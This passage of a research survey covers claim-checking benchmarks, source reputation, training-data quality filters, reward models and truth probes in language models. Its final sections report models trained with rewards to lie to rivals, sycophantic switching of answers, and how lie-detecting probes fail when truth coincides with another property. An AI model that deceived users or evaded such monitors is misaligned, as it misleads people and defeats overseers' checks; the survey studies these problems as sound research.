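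The 2026 successor adds images. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automated Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, report a winning score of 54.55% on 352 test claims, against 11.36% for the baseline. The baseline writes five questions about each claim and retrieves up to 30 matching texts or picks out an image for each question that needs outside information. Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, took third place with a simpler design that uses one language model query per claim and one reverse image search (which finds other pages with the same picture) per image.

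The two winning scores, 33% and 55%, came from different claims and rules, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. Current models are much stronger than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the 2026 baseline used, so new systems would probably score higher.

Selection affects these benchmarks as well. Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that look false, and 78.1% of the 2026 test claims have the verdict "refuted" (95.3% in the training set). A system that answered "refuted" every time would score nothing without evidence, but if it found enough evidence for 70% of the claims, whatever their verdict, it would match the winner without checking any claim against that evidence. The score is therefore a better indicator of how well a system finds evidence than of how well it judges it.

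### Choosing which evidence to trust

A retrieval system needs a way to handle disagreement among the texts it finds, which makes outlet reputation relevant again. The 2026 baseline ranks texts by how many words they share with its question, giving rare words more weight, so a page that repeats a false claim word for word can rank very high. Aslett and colleagues found that people searching for information about false stories often got results from unreliable sites, and an automated system that searches the same web faces the same risk.

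Suppose one page supports a claim and another contradicts it. If the first comes from an outlet that is right 95% of the time on such questions, the second from one that is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the odds that the claim is true are

(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.60) = 12.7 to 1,

assuming that it was equally likely to be true or false beforehand. That is a probability of about 93%. Ignoring reputation would leave it at 50%.

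This seems a much better use of reputation than as an outlet label. The rating affects how much weight a piece of evidence gets, and the system can still judge a claim true even if a disreputable site made it. An evidence-based system could have checked the Daily Mail's report on Roy Moore's lawsuit against the BBC's report from the same day and accepted the story.

For small sites, there may be little to base the weights on. The 2018 survey cites a finding that most publishers of false stories in the PolitiFact and GossipCop collections had published only one. It also warns that relying too much on a speaker's or publisher's standing could silence minority voices. A wrong rating would affect every claim for which the outlet supplies evidence. When only one outlet has reported something, the verdict again depends almost entirely on that outlet's reputation.

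The AVerImaTeC organisers tried to limit the collection they supplied for retrieval to pages published before the claim, and left out fact-checking sites, so that a system could not copy the verdict. They also added misleading results by changing names, dates and events in the search queries. These irrelevant pages make retrieval harder, but handling them is a different problem from handling a relevant page that is wrong.

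### False details in mostly true stories

Even when articles are checked one by one, each gets a single label, though it may be mostly true. *MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined 280 fake news stories, each paired with a real story on the same subject, to find which words were false. Two annotators compared the pairs sentence by sentence, 1,749 sentences in all, and marked the shortest stretch of words, or *span*, that differed from the real story.

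In one real article, nearly 40% of the US institutions in a survey of 250 reported a drop in applications from international students. In the fake version, almost 70% of all US colleges reported an increase of at least 1% over two years. The annotators marked six spans in that sentence, including the percentage, the word "increase" and the time period. The rest of the sentence meant the same as the original, and some other sentences in the stories were entirely true.

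An article-level label applies to every sentence in the article. In training, a true sentence inside a fake story therefore counts as an example of fake news, just as a true article from a badly rated outlet does with outlet labels. A classifier might still learn which sentences matter by comparing many articles, but the label doesn't mark them. A story with one wrong figure also gets the same label as a complete invention.

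Span labels are hard to predict. Liu and colleagues gave 15 language models both the real and the fake story, told them to treat the real one as correct, and asked them to mark the false spans. The models therefore did not have to search for evidence or decide which outlet to trust. Even so, the best exact F1 was about 0.30, from DeepSeek's reasoning model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost as high. Counting any overlap as a match raised the best score to 0.43. On samples of 30 stories, the annotators agreed with each other at 0.70 to 0.76 for exact spans and about 0.85 for overlapping ones.

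Part of the gap comes from the rules for marking spans. The models often marked a whole phrase where the annotators had marked one word, or joined two errors into one span. They also had only instructions and at most one example, and Liu and colleagues expect that training on the task would help.

The labels don't always mark falsehoods. Annotators marked any detail missing from the real story, even though it could be true. They also marked spelling mistakes, reasoning that a carefully edited outlet would have caught them. One of the six spans in the sentence about student applications is the word "recieved", which is a clue about who wrote the story but has no bearing on whether applications rose. DeepSeek's model often identified such misspellings but did not label them as misinformation, which lowered its score.

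## Source and style cues in language model training

Many claim-checking systems now run on large language models, and building such a model involves choices much like labelling articles by outlet. Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Since much of the web is spam, boilerplate and broken pages, they usually run a quality filter beforehand, a small classifier that scores every page, and drop the pages that score low.

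### What the GPT-3 filter measured

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, a logistic regression on words and short phrases. Its examples of high-quality text came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked in popular Reddit posts. Its examples of low-quality text were a random sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The rebuilt filter distinguished the two groups with 91.7% accuracy on new text.

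Treating pages from favoured sources as examples of high quality is close to training on outlet labels, because every page takes its label from its source. The choice of sources can also conflict with outlet raters' judgements. The Daily Mail was the ninth most common site in OpenWebText, with 58,000 pages, so its articles served as examples of high quality. Its articles are labelled "unreliable" in the dataset that Zhou and colleagues studied.

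To test whether the filter tracked factuality, Gururangan and colleagues used it to score about 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factuality and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085 on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions).

With small samples, that result could hide a real difference, but these samples are large. For groups of n and m articles, a given p-value corresponds to a largest gap of roughly

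D = √( ½ ln(2/p) × (n + m) / (n × m) ),

which comes to 0.019. Wherever one set the cut-off, the share of articles that passed would differ by no more than about two percentage points between the two groups.

The test used outlet ratings, so it didn't directly measure whether articles were true. In the New York University sample, false or misleading articles were about 35 points more common at low-quality outlets than at mainstream ones. If the same difference held here and nothing else differed, a two-point gap would mean that the pass rates for true and false articles were within about five points of each other.

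The high- and low-rated outlets probably did differ in the subjects they covered, however. When Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. If the low-rated outlets wrote more about politics, that could have hidden a modest tendency for the filter to score accurate reporting higher. A better test would compare true and false articles on the same subject.

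Other features that affected the filter's scores had little to do with accuracy. Doubling the length of a school article raised its score by nine points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by five. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question, with essays about advertising scoring roughly 70 points above essays about travelling in a group. Even among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

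### Newer filters

A popular current filter for training data comes from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a benchmark for comparing training datasets. Its positive examples are OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses, and top-voted answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a filter on the same kind of data and suggests that the filter may have learned to treat the news article format as a sign of low quality. A filter that did this would remove accurate and inaccurate reporting alike.

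FineWeb-Edu, another widely used dataset, selects pages for educational value rather than favouring particular sources. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), the language model Llama 3 rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5, and a small classifier learned to imitate its ratings. The dataset keeps pages that score at least 3.

Developers have also moved away from a single cut-off. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes dropping the worst 40% of pages within each topic and repeating the best ones up to seven times. Ranking pages within a topic should reduce subject preferences like the GPT-3 filter's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sorts pages into twenty tiers. Its developers judged their classifier by its agreement with other quality judgements and by how efficiently models learned from the resulting data. Models learned 1.35 times as efficiently as with DCLM's filter. Neither measure assesses whether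 the pages are accurate, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 factuality test on these newer filters.

To test whether the filters respond to style, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the average scores from two Nvidia filters rose slightly more. Between 5% and 7% of the rewritten pages moved from a score of two or lower to a pass. The average rose in all 26 subject areas they checked.

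Some of that increase may be justified, since a tidy encyclopedia entry is easier to learn from than a cluttered web page. But the rewriting added no facts, so a page with a false claim would presumably gain as much as an accurate one. Part of the problem comes from the original ratings. On 100 pages, human annotators gave scores that averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on typical pages may be smaller.

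Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analysed filters that learn to tell a favoured set of documents from ordinary web text. If the classifier is as good as possible, a page x gets the score

s(x) = p_high(x) / (p_high(x) + p_low(x)),

where p_high(x) and p_low(x) are the probabilities of finding that page in the favoured set and in the ordinary web text. This is the earlier formula for outlet labels with just two outlets of equal size, and veracity is again missing from it.

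These filters improve models' benchmark results. Nait Saada and colleagues attribute this partly to the formula's denominator, which lets a page score highly by being unlike ordinary web text and so removes a lot of junk. They then tested whether the scores measure quality in a stronger sense. If some text is cleaner and easier to learn from, a model trained on it should do better even on messy text than a model trained on the messy text itself. This happened when they mixed clean and messy documents themselves, but not when they used the filter's ranking. They conclude that the filter's scores are closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

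### Which outlets leave the training data

Publishers also affect what models learn, because they can ask AI companies not to crawl their sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the instructions that 3,668 news outlets give to crawlers. Of the outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting, 55.4% disallowed OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low.

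The share of text from highly rated outlets also fell in FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu is drawn, from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. Over a similar period, the share of FineWeb that scored high enough for FineWeb-Edu grew, from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. News is a small part of the web, so both trends can easily occur together, but the educational score evidently did not reflect the decline in text from highly rated outlets.

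Some publishers, including the Washington Post and Le Monde, have licensing deals with OpenAI and allow its crawlers while blocking those of other companies. A company may therefore have text that the public datasets lack, so the loss of highly rated outlets from those datasets doesn't show that models have become less accurate.

### Learning which sources to trust

So far, reputation and style have decided which text a model sees. A model might also learn from the text itself which sources to rely on, and that could be useful. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with invented sources. They used facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random aliases. Training had two stages:

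1. An open language model called Pythia learned from questions and answers about the aliases, and from "definitions" that stated who each alias was. Every definition began with one of two tags, both random strings. Definitions with tag A were always right, so if one said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" fitted Cleopatra. Definitions with tag B were always wrong.
2. The model then learned from definitions of new aliases, some with tag A and some with tag B, but without any questions or answers about them.

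Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had carried tag A. Nothing in the second stage indicated which definitions were reliable, so the model must have carried over what it had learned about the tags. The effect was small but consistent across 20 repetitions, and stronger in larger models.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then tested tags that were imperfectly reliable. When the tags predicted nothing, the model relied on whether a definition fitted the answers it had seen. When the tags were right 95% of the time, it relied more on the tag. It absorbed wrong definitions with tag A more than right definitions with tag B, even though its training data contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the right ones. A detector trained on outlet labels makes the same mistake of relying on source cues over evidence about the content.

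It isn't clear how well this carries over to real text. Definitions with a third tag, first introduced in the second stage, did better on one test than definitions with tag A, and the researchers couldn't explain why. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used more realistic documents, training models on collections of text that all asserted the same false fact and varying the people and institutions named in them. Replacing these with well-known or believable invented ones, or removing them, made no large difference to how far the model adopted the false fact. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced adoption somewhat.

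The two results are compatible. The new documents in the second study all agreed, so the model had less need to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. Reputation should matter more when sources conflict.

### Clusters of truthful authors

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that language models learn to distinguish truth from falsehood by learning about sources. Text on the web isn't labelled as true or false, but the US public health agency and the BBC tend to be right about many things and to write in similar ways, while conspiracy sites differ from them in both accuracy and style. A model that predicts text well would learn to recognise these groups, which Joshi and colleagues call *personas*. It could then continue a text as a truthful author would, even on a subject where it had seen little from that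 author.

Their main evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They trained the Alpaca model further on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on untruthful answers instead or, as a control, on ordinary questions from two other collections, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table shows the share of the model's answers that were truthful, both on TruthfulQA and on a second set of misconceptions from the BIG-bench benchmark.

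| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The questions are unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model anything about the climate. The large gain on new questions therefore suggests that the model learned something general. (Joshi and colleagues could also partly predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer would be truthful before it gave one.)

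The model may not have learned truthfulness, though. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, so "no" is often the right answer. A model that had only learned to contradict the question would do much better on TruthfulQA and only slightly better elsewhere. The table shows roughly this pattern. The gain on BIG-bench was 5 points, and each score had a margin of error of more than 10 points. The drop after training on untruthful answers was clearer. Joshi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the features that define a truthful persona are spurious.

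The researchers also built an artificial world in which they controlled who told the truth. Simulated authors wrote equations with made-up operators, and each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. In one version, some authors were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. A small language model trained on these equations gave mostly true answers when it continued a reliable author's work with an operator that author had never used.

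In the other version, each of the main authors was right about some operators and wrong about others. The model gave false answers when it answered as the most truthful author, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about the new operator. Relying on resemblance works only if authors who are alike in other ways are also alike in accuracy. That often fails for news sites, such as the conspiracy outlets in the study by Verhoeven and colleagues that were unreliable only on certain topics.

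A rival explanation, which doesn't involve authors, is that models favour truth because errors are usually inconsistent with one another. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines why training should favour correct answers even when they are no more frequent than errors and look the same. It trains models on mathematical problems that appear with both right and wrong solutions, and varies how the errors are structured. If this explanation is right, a self-consistent falsehood, such as a well-developed conspiracy theory, should be much harder for models to reject.

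The study also identifies a flaw in a common way of measuring whether models favor correct answers, which is to compare the probability of the correct answer with that of a single error. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of ten different errors a probability of 0.05. The correct answer is ten times as likely as any single error, yet the model is wrong half the time. Adding up the probabilities of all the errors before making the comparison avoids this problem.

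### Attaching web addresses

Developers can label training text with its source so that a language model doesn't have to infer it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's site address, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 50% more text.

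A language model given a page's web address still has to predict the words on the page, whereas a detector trained on outlet labels only has to predict the label. The language model can therefore learn that a site is usually unreliable without having to treat everything on it as false.

The TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but this is weak evidence that addresses make a model more truthful. Each result comes from one training run and at most 1,000 questions, so sampling error alone could explain much of the difference. The ordinary model trained on 50% more text also reached 37.8%, so the addresses may just have improved the model overall.

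Gao and colleagues also replaced each address with a meaningless code, and the average score was the same. The model therefore needed only a marker of which pages belonged together, not a site's name or anything other pages had said about it. The experiments don't show whether the model used these groupings to identify which groups were worth learning from or merely to organise what it learned.

A language model can learn to treat a real web address as something like a reputation. The model got 60.9% right on a test of common sense when each question followed the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. It got 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no address. Invented addresses also helped, including "factquizmaster.com" on general knowledge questions. The model had therefore learned to respond to what a trustworthy address looks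 like, and anyone could register an address that looks that way.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the gain with Gao and colleagues' recipe. They had more success mixing pages with and without addresses throughout training. Their model then needed 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to match an ordinary one trained on 100 billion, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the average score rose from 46.7% to 46.9%. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a likely reason in experiments with artificial languages. A model that has learned to rely on such information becomes worse at inferring it from a short prompt.

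Fan and colleagues also tried attaching FineWeb-Edu's quality scores instead of addresses, but these didn't speed up training. The scores are computed from the page's text, which the model sees anyway, whereas an address can add information that the text doesn't reveal.

### Rewards for answers that read well

After pretraining, developers train models to give better answers. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will choose. The language model then practises giving answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores R(A) and R(B), its predicted probability that a person prefers A is

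1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

The label records which answer a rater preferred, whether or not that answer is true. A rater who can't check the answers has to judge them by how they read, and may choose the one that is longer, more confident or better laid out.

Suppose a reward model is trained on raters' choices in 1,000 hypothetical pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The incorrect answer is more polished in half the pairs, and the correct answer is more polished in the rest. Raters recognise the correct answer 40% of the time and otherwise choose the more polished one. They therefore choose the correct answer in all 500 pairs where it is more polished. In the other 500, they choose the correct answer 200 times and the incorrect one 300 times.

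A reward model that scored only polish would correctly predict 800 of the 1,000 choices, compared with 700 for one that scored only correctness. As with outlet labels, training would favour polish over perfect fact-checking, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't help.

Correctness would predict raters' choices better than polish if raters had the time and tools to recognise the correct answer in more than half the pairs. Developers could also show raters only pairs of equally polished answers. Polish would then no longer predict their choices, and raters would have to guess when they couldn't tell which answer was correct. Across all pairs, they would choose the correct answer about 70% of the time.

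Developers often replace human raters with an automatic judge, which can make errors of its own. In the TruthfulQA results above, Alpaca's score from the automatic judge barely changed after training on MS MARCO (39.0% to 37.8%), but its score from human judges fell from 31.7% to 21.3%. A developer who used only the automatic judge would have missed the decline. The human judges were the researchers themselves, and the margins of error are 6 to 7 points, so these results suggest a problem but don't measure it precisely.

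### Sources in the prompt

After training, models often have to weigh sources returned by a search engine. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, which is a reasonable default. But repeating the information from the less credible source was enough to reverse the preference. Because websites copy from each other, a false story may well appear more often than its correction.

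Models can also fail to use information about reliability when they have it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with an answer from a "predictor" and a statement of how often the predictor was right. If that rate is r, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options, the odds that the suggested answer is correct should be multiplied by

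3r / (1 − r).

At 25% this equals 1, so the suggestion provides no information and should have no effect. At 0%, the model should rule out the suggested answer. Both models moved substantially towards the suggested answer in both cases. They also moved further towards it when the predictor was right 1% of the time than when it was right 5% of the time, the opposite of what should happen.

A model asked to rate news outlets may have memorised published ratings, in which case close agreement with them would not be evidence of its own judgement. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compares models' assessments of 2,302 news outlets with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and also examines how the models build their assessments.

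A model with accurate source ratings still needs a rule for using them. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy, gives a model a single untrustworthy document that contains an answer to a question, and the correct response is to decline to answer. This is sensible when the model has no other information. But always ignoring such sources would discard a lot of accurate reporting, since about half the articles from low-quality outlets in the New York University sample were true.

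*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark called Learn2Discern, which attributes altered answers to real news outlets. The benchmark separates a model's failure to judge an outlet's reliability correctly from its failure to act on a correct judgment. The paper also found that any single rating of an outlet is limited because the outlet's credibility depends on the claim. A financial newspaper may be an excellent source on interest rates and a poor one on vaccines.

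## Truth probes inside language models

A language model's answers don't always match what it represents as true, so researchers also look inside the model. As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is true. Probes learn from labelled examples, as misinformation detectors do, so they can also learn shortcuts.

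### How to build a probe

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) follows the usual procedure. Its main model is a version of Llama 3.1 with 32 layers (successive stages of processing).

1. Collect statements with true-or-false labels. One of their sets has 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false.
2. Feed each statement to the model and record the activations at one layer for the final full stop. By that point the model has processed the whole sentence. The result is a list of 4,096 numbers.
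3. Train a linear classifier on 70% of these lists. It learns one weight for each of the 4,096 positions.
4. Test it on the other 30%.

Let h be the list for one statement, minus the average list in the training data, and let w be the list of weights. The probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true is

1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)),

where w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. This is logistic regression, which Bašić and colleagues applied to word counts. Researchers call w a *truth direction*, because moving the activations along it raises the probe's estimate.

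A probe with 4,096 weights might find a pattern in almost anything. To test for this, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced a model's internal weights with random numbers and trained probes on the randomized model. These probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes on the original model. The original model's probes were therefore detecting something it had learned, though this control can't identify what.

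### Properties that coincide with truth

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that a probe learns to predict the label, which may not be the same as recognising truth. To label statements reliably, researchers have to choose clear, uncontroversial facts, which also tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify online and written in the style of Wikipedia. If every true statement in the training data is commonly believed and no false one is, the labels fit truth and common belief equally well, and adding more statements of the same kind doesn't help separate the two.

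This problem is worse with outlet labels, because a classifier that recognises outlets fits them better than a perfect fact-checker would. The labels used to train a probe are usually correct for each statement, so a probe that recognises truth fits them at least as well as one that uses a shortcut. Training can still produce a probe that uses the shortcut, but the labels don't favour it.

Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on an early Llama model with 33 billion parameters and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on the negated versions, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

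Dropping the labels doesn't remove the difficulty. A method by Burns and colleagues trains a probe on pairs, each consisting of a statement and its negation, without revealing which is true. If p and q are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two, training minimises

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)².

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes the probe for giving every sentence 0.5. But a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it also makes both terms zero. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, their probes mostly learned this solution, with accuracy between 50% and 57%.

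The wording of a statement can also reveal its label. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how accurately a classifier could label statements using only words and short sequences of letters, without a language model. It did little better than guessing on most of the truth datasets, but it was 97% to 99% accurate on two sets of statements about which number is larger or smaller. For example, a statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" can usually be labeled true without knowing the second number. A high probe score on those two sets is therefore very weak evidence that the language model represents truth.

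Garg then trained the wording classifier on the number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations. It fell to 49%, while published probes reached 97% on the same test. This is strong evidence that those probes had learned more than wording, but they may have learned another property that carries over from numbers to translations, such as whether a statement is commonly believed.

### An experiment in which the labels coincide

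Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, created a setting in which truth coincides completely with another property, then separated the two. In a game, a model's instructions state a secret value, either 0 or 1. A user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the code that links letters to values changes each time, so predicting the letter isn't enough to predict the value.

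With an ally, the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could learn either. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for the true value is a on rival trials, its AUROC for the required answer must be 1 − a.

The main test used Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, which Jayabahu had trained with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials, which means it ranked them almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value was still recoverable from them. A researcher who had only the first probe and assumed that it measured truth might have concluded instead that the model had learned to hide the truth or had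 stopped representing it.

| Model | Why it gave false answers | False answers to rivals | AUROC, trained on allies | AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Reward training | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward training | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instructions | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, different training settings | Same value for every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
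| Mistral 7B | Same value for every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the last two rows, the model had learned to give every rival the same value, which was wrong about half the time. The probes trained on allies still tracked the truth fairly well in those rows. A probe can therefore still learn the right property when two properties have the same labels in the training data, but the training data can't show which one it has learned.

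Ordinary validation can miss this completely. In a further test, Jayabahu trained one probe on one prompt and a second probe on another. Both were 100% accurate on new ally trials with the first prompt, but on the same rival trials the first probe scored 0.080 and the second scored 0.986.

Wan and colleagues saw much the same thing when they reversed the link between tone and label for misinformation detectors. Jayabahu's remedy is to train on examples in which the two properties disagree. This requires labelled lies, which someone monitoring a model that nobody has caught lying may not have. The probe trained on both groups also had about twice as many examples, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

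The perfect scores may only show that the probe decodes a copy of the secret value, since the instructions state it. In another version of the game, the model had to compute the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both groups did no better than chance up to layer 16 of Gemma, then reached 1.000 at deeper layers. When the instructions stated the value, a probe could decode it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was decoding a value the model had computed, but no model lied reliably in the queue version.

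### Tests on new kinds of statement

Probes on newer models still misclassify negated statements at some layers. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and from layer 4 onwards the probes classified these almost perfectly. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs close to 0. This would happen if the probes detected whether the city and country match, because a match makes the plain statement true and the negated one false. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds of statement well.

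In Jayabahu's game, by contrast, probes trained on allies worked at earlier layers of the models that lied, but their results reversed at later layers, where the model is closer to producing its answer. Choosing a middle layer may avoid the negation problem, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe measures truth.

Probes also did worse when checking a statement took several steps. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many cities in a list of two are in a given country. It had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists.

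In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a wider range of statements, covering five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but all the probes did badly on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

One of these was sycophantic lying. The researchers first asked the model a science or mathematics question on its own. They then asked it again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer, and counted a switch to that answer as a lie. A model might reasonably give weight to the opinion of someone with a PhD in the subject, so some of these cases may not be lies and may give a truth probe no clear falsehood to detect.

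In the other kind, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so these counted as honest and true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary facts. A score below 0.5 is expected because the labels are the exact reverse of truth. Reversing the probe's scores would give an AUROC of about 0.72, so it had probably learned something about truth.

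A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, and that training on a single domain can fail to find it. But to succeed on the prompt about the dishonest person, the combined probe must classify true statements as lies, so its target is closer to whether a statement is honest in context than to whether it is true. Its training data also included examples from every domain in the test, and Ying and colleagues warn that it might miss new forms of deception.

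### Is there one truth direction?

Two papers from June 2025 seem to report opposite results. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and mathematics. Most of the resulting directions had little in common, and most probes transferred poorly to other sets. The main exception was probes trained on similar sets of trivia questions. Performance also dropped sharply when probes were trained on six sets and tested on the seventh.

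Bao and colleagues found that transfer depends on how capable the model is. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B but succeeded on all six with the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on question-answering tasks. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a very lenient threshold.

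Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the labels describe. Bao and colleagues mostly trained probes to judge statements that the model read, while Azizian and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. A model that gives a wrong answer may well represent it as true. If so, the probe has no internal sign of falsehood to detect and must rely on signs of difficulty or uncertainty, which could easily differ between arithmetic and trivia.

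Azizian and colleagues may also have exaggerated the differences between directions by comparing them with cosine similarity, which counts thousands of positions equally, even those where the activations barely vary. Ying and colleagues gave more weight to positions where the activations vary more. Their measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This weakens the geometric argument for separate directions, but not the finding that the probes transferred poorly.

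The two groups' results on joint training agree more than their conclusions do. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on all seven sets, including the one they tested it on, it did only slightly worse than a specialised probe. Both groups therefore found that one probe can cover many domains if its training data includes them. Neither result gives much reason to expect the probe to work on a domain missing from that data.

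### Changes of wording and style

Most transfer tests change several things at once, including the subject, the writing style and how the false statements were written. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) changed them one at a time. The study used 500 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset, each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model rewrote them in four styles: a textbook, a patient's question, a doctor's shorthand note, and casual internet writing. Probes trained on the textbook style had an average AUROC of 0.775 across four small models when tested on new questions in that style.

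| What changed between training and testing | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam collection (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Exam collection (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

When the style changed, the probes lost about a third of their advantage over guessing. RoBERTa lost roughly as much on PolitiFact's checked stories after Wu and colleagues rewrote them, and far more on articles with outlet labels, though the measures differ. Training the probes on all four styles recovered about 0.06 of the 0.10 they had lost.

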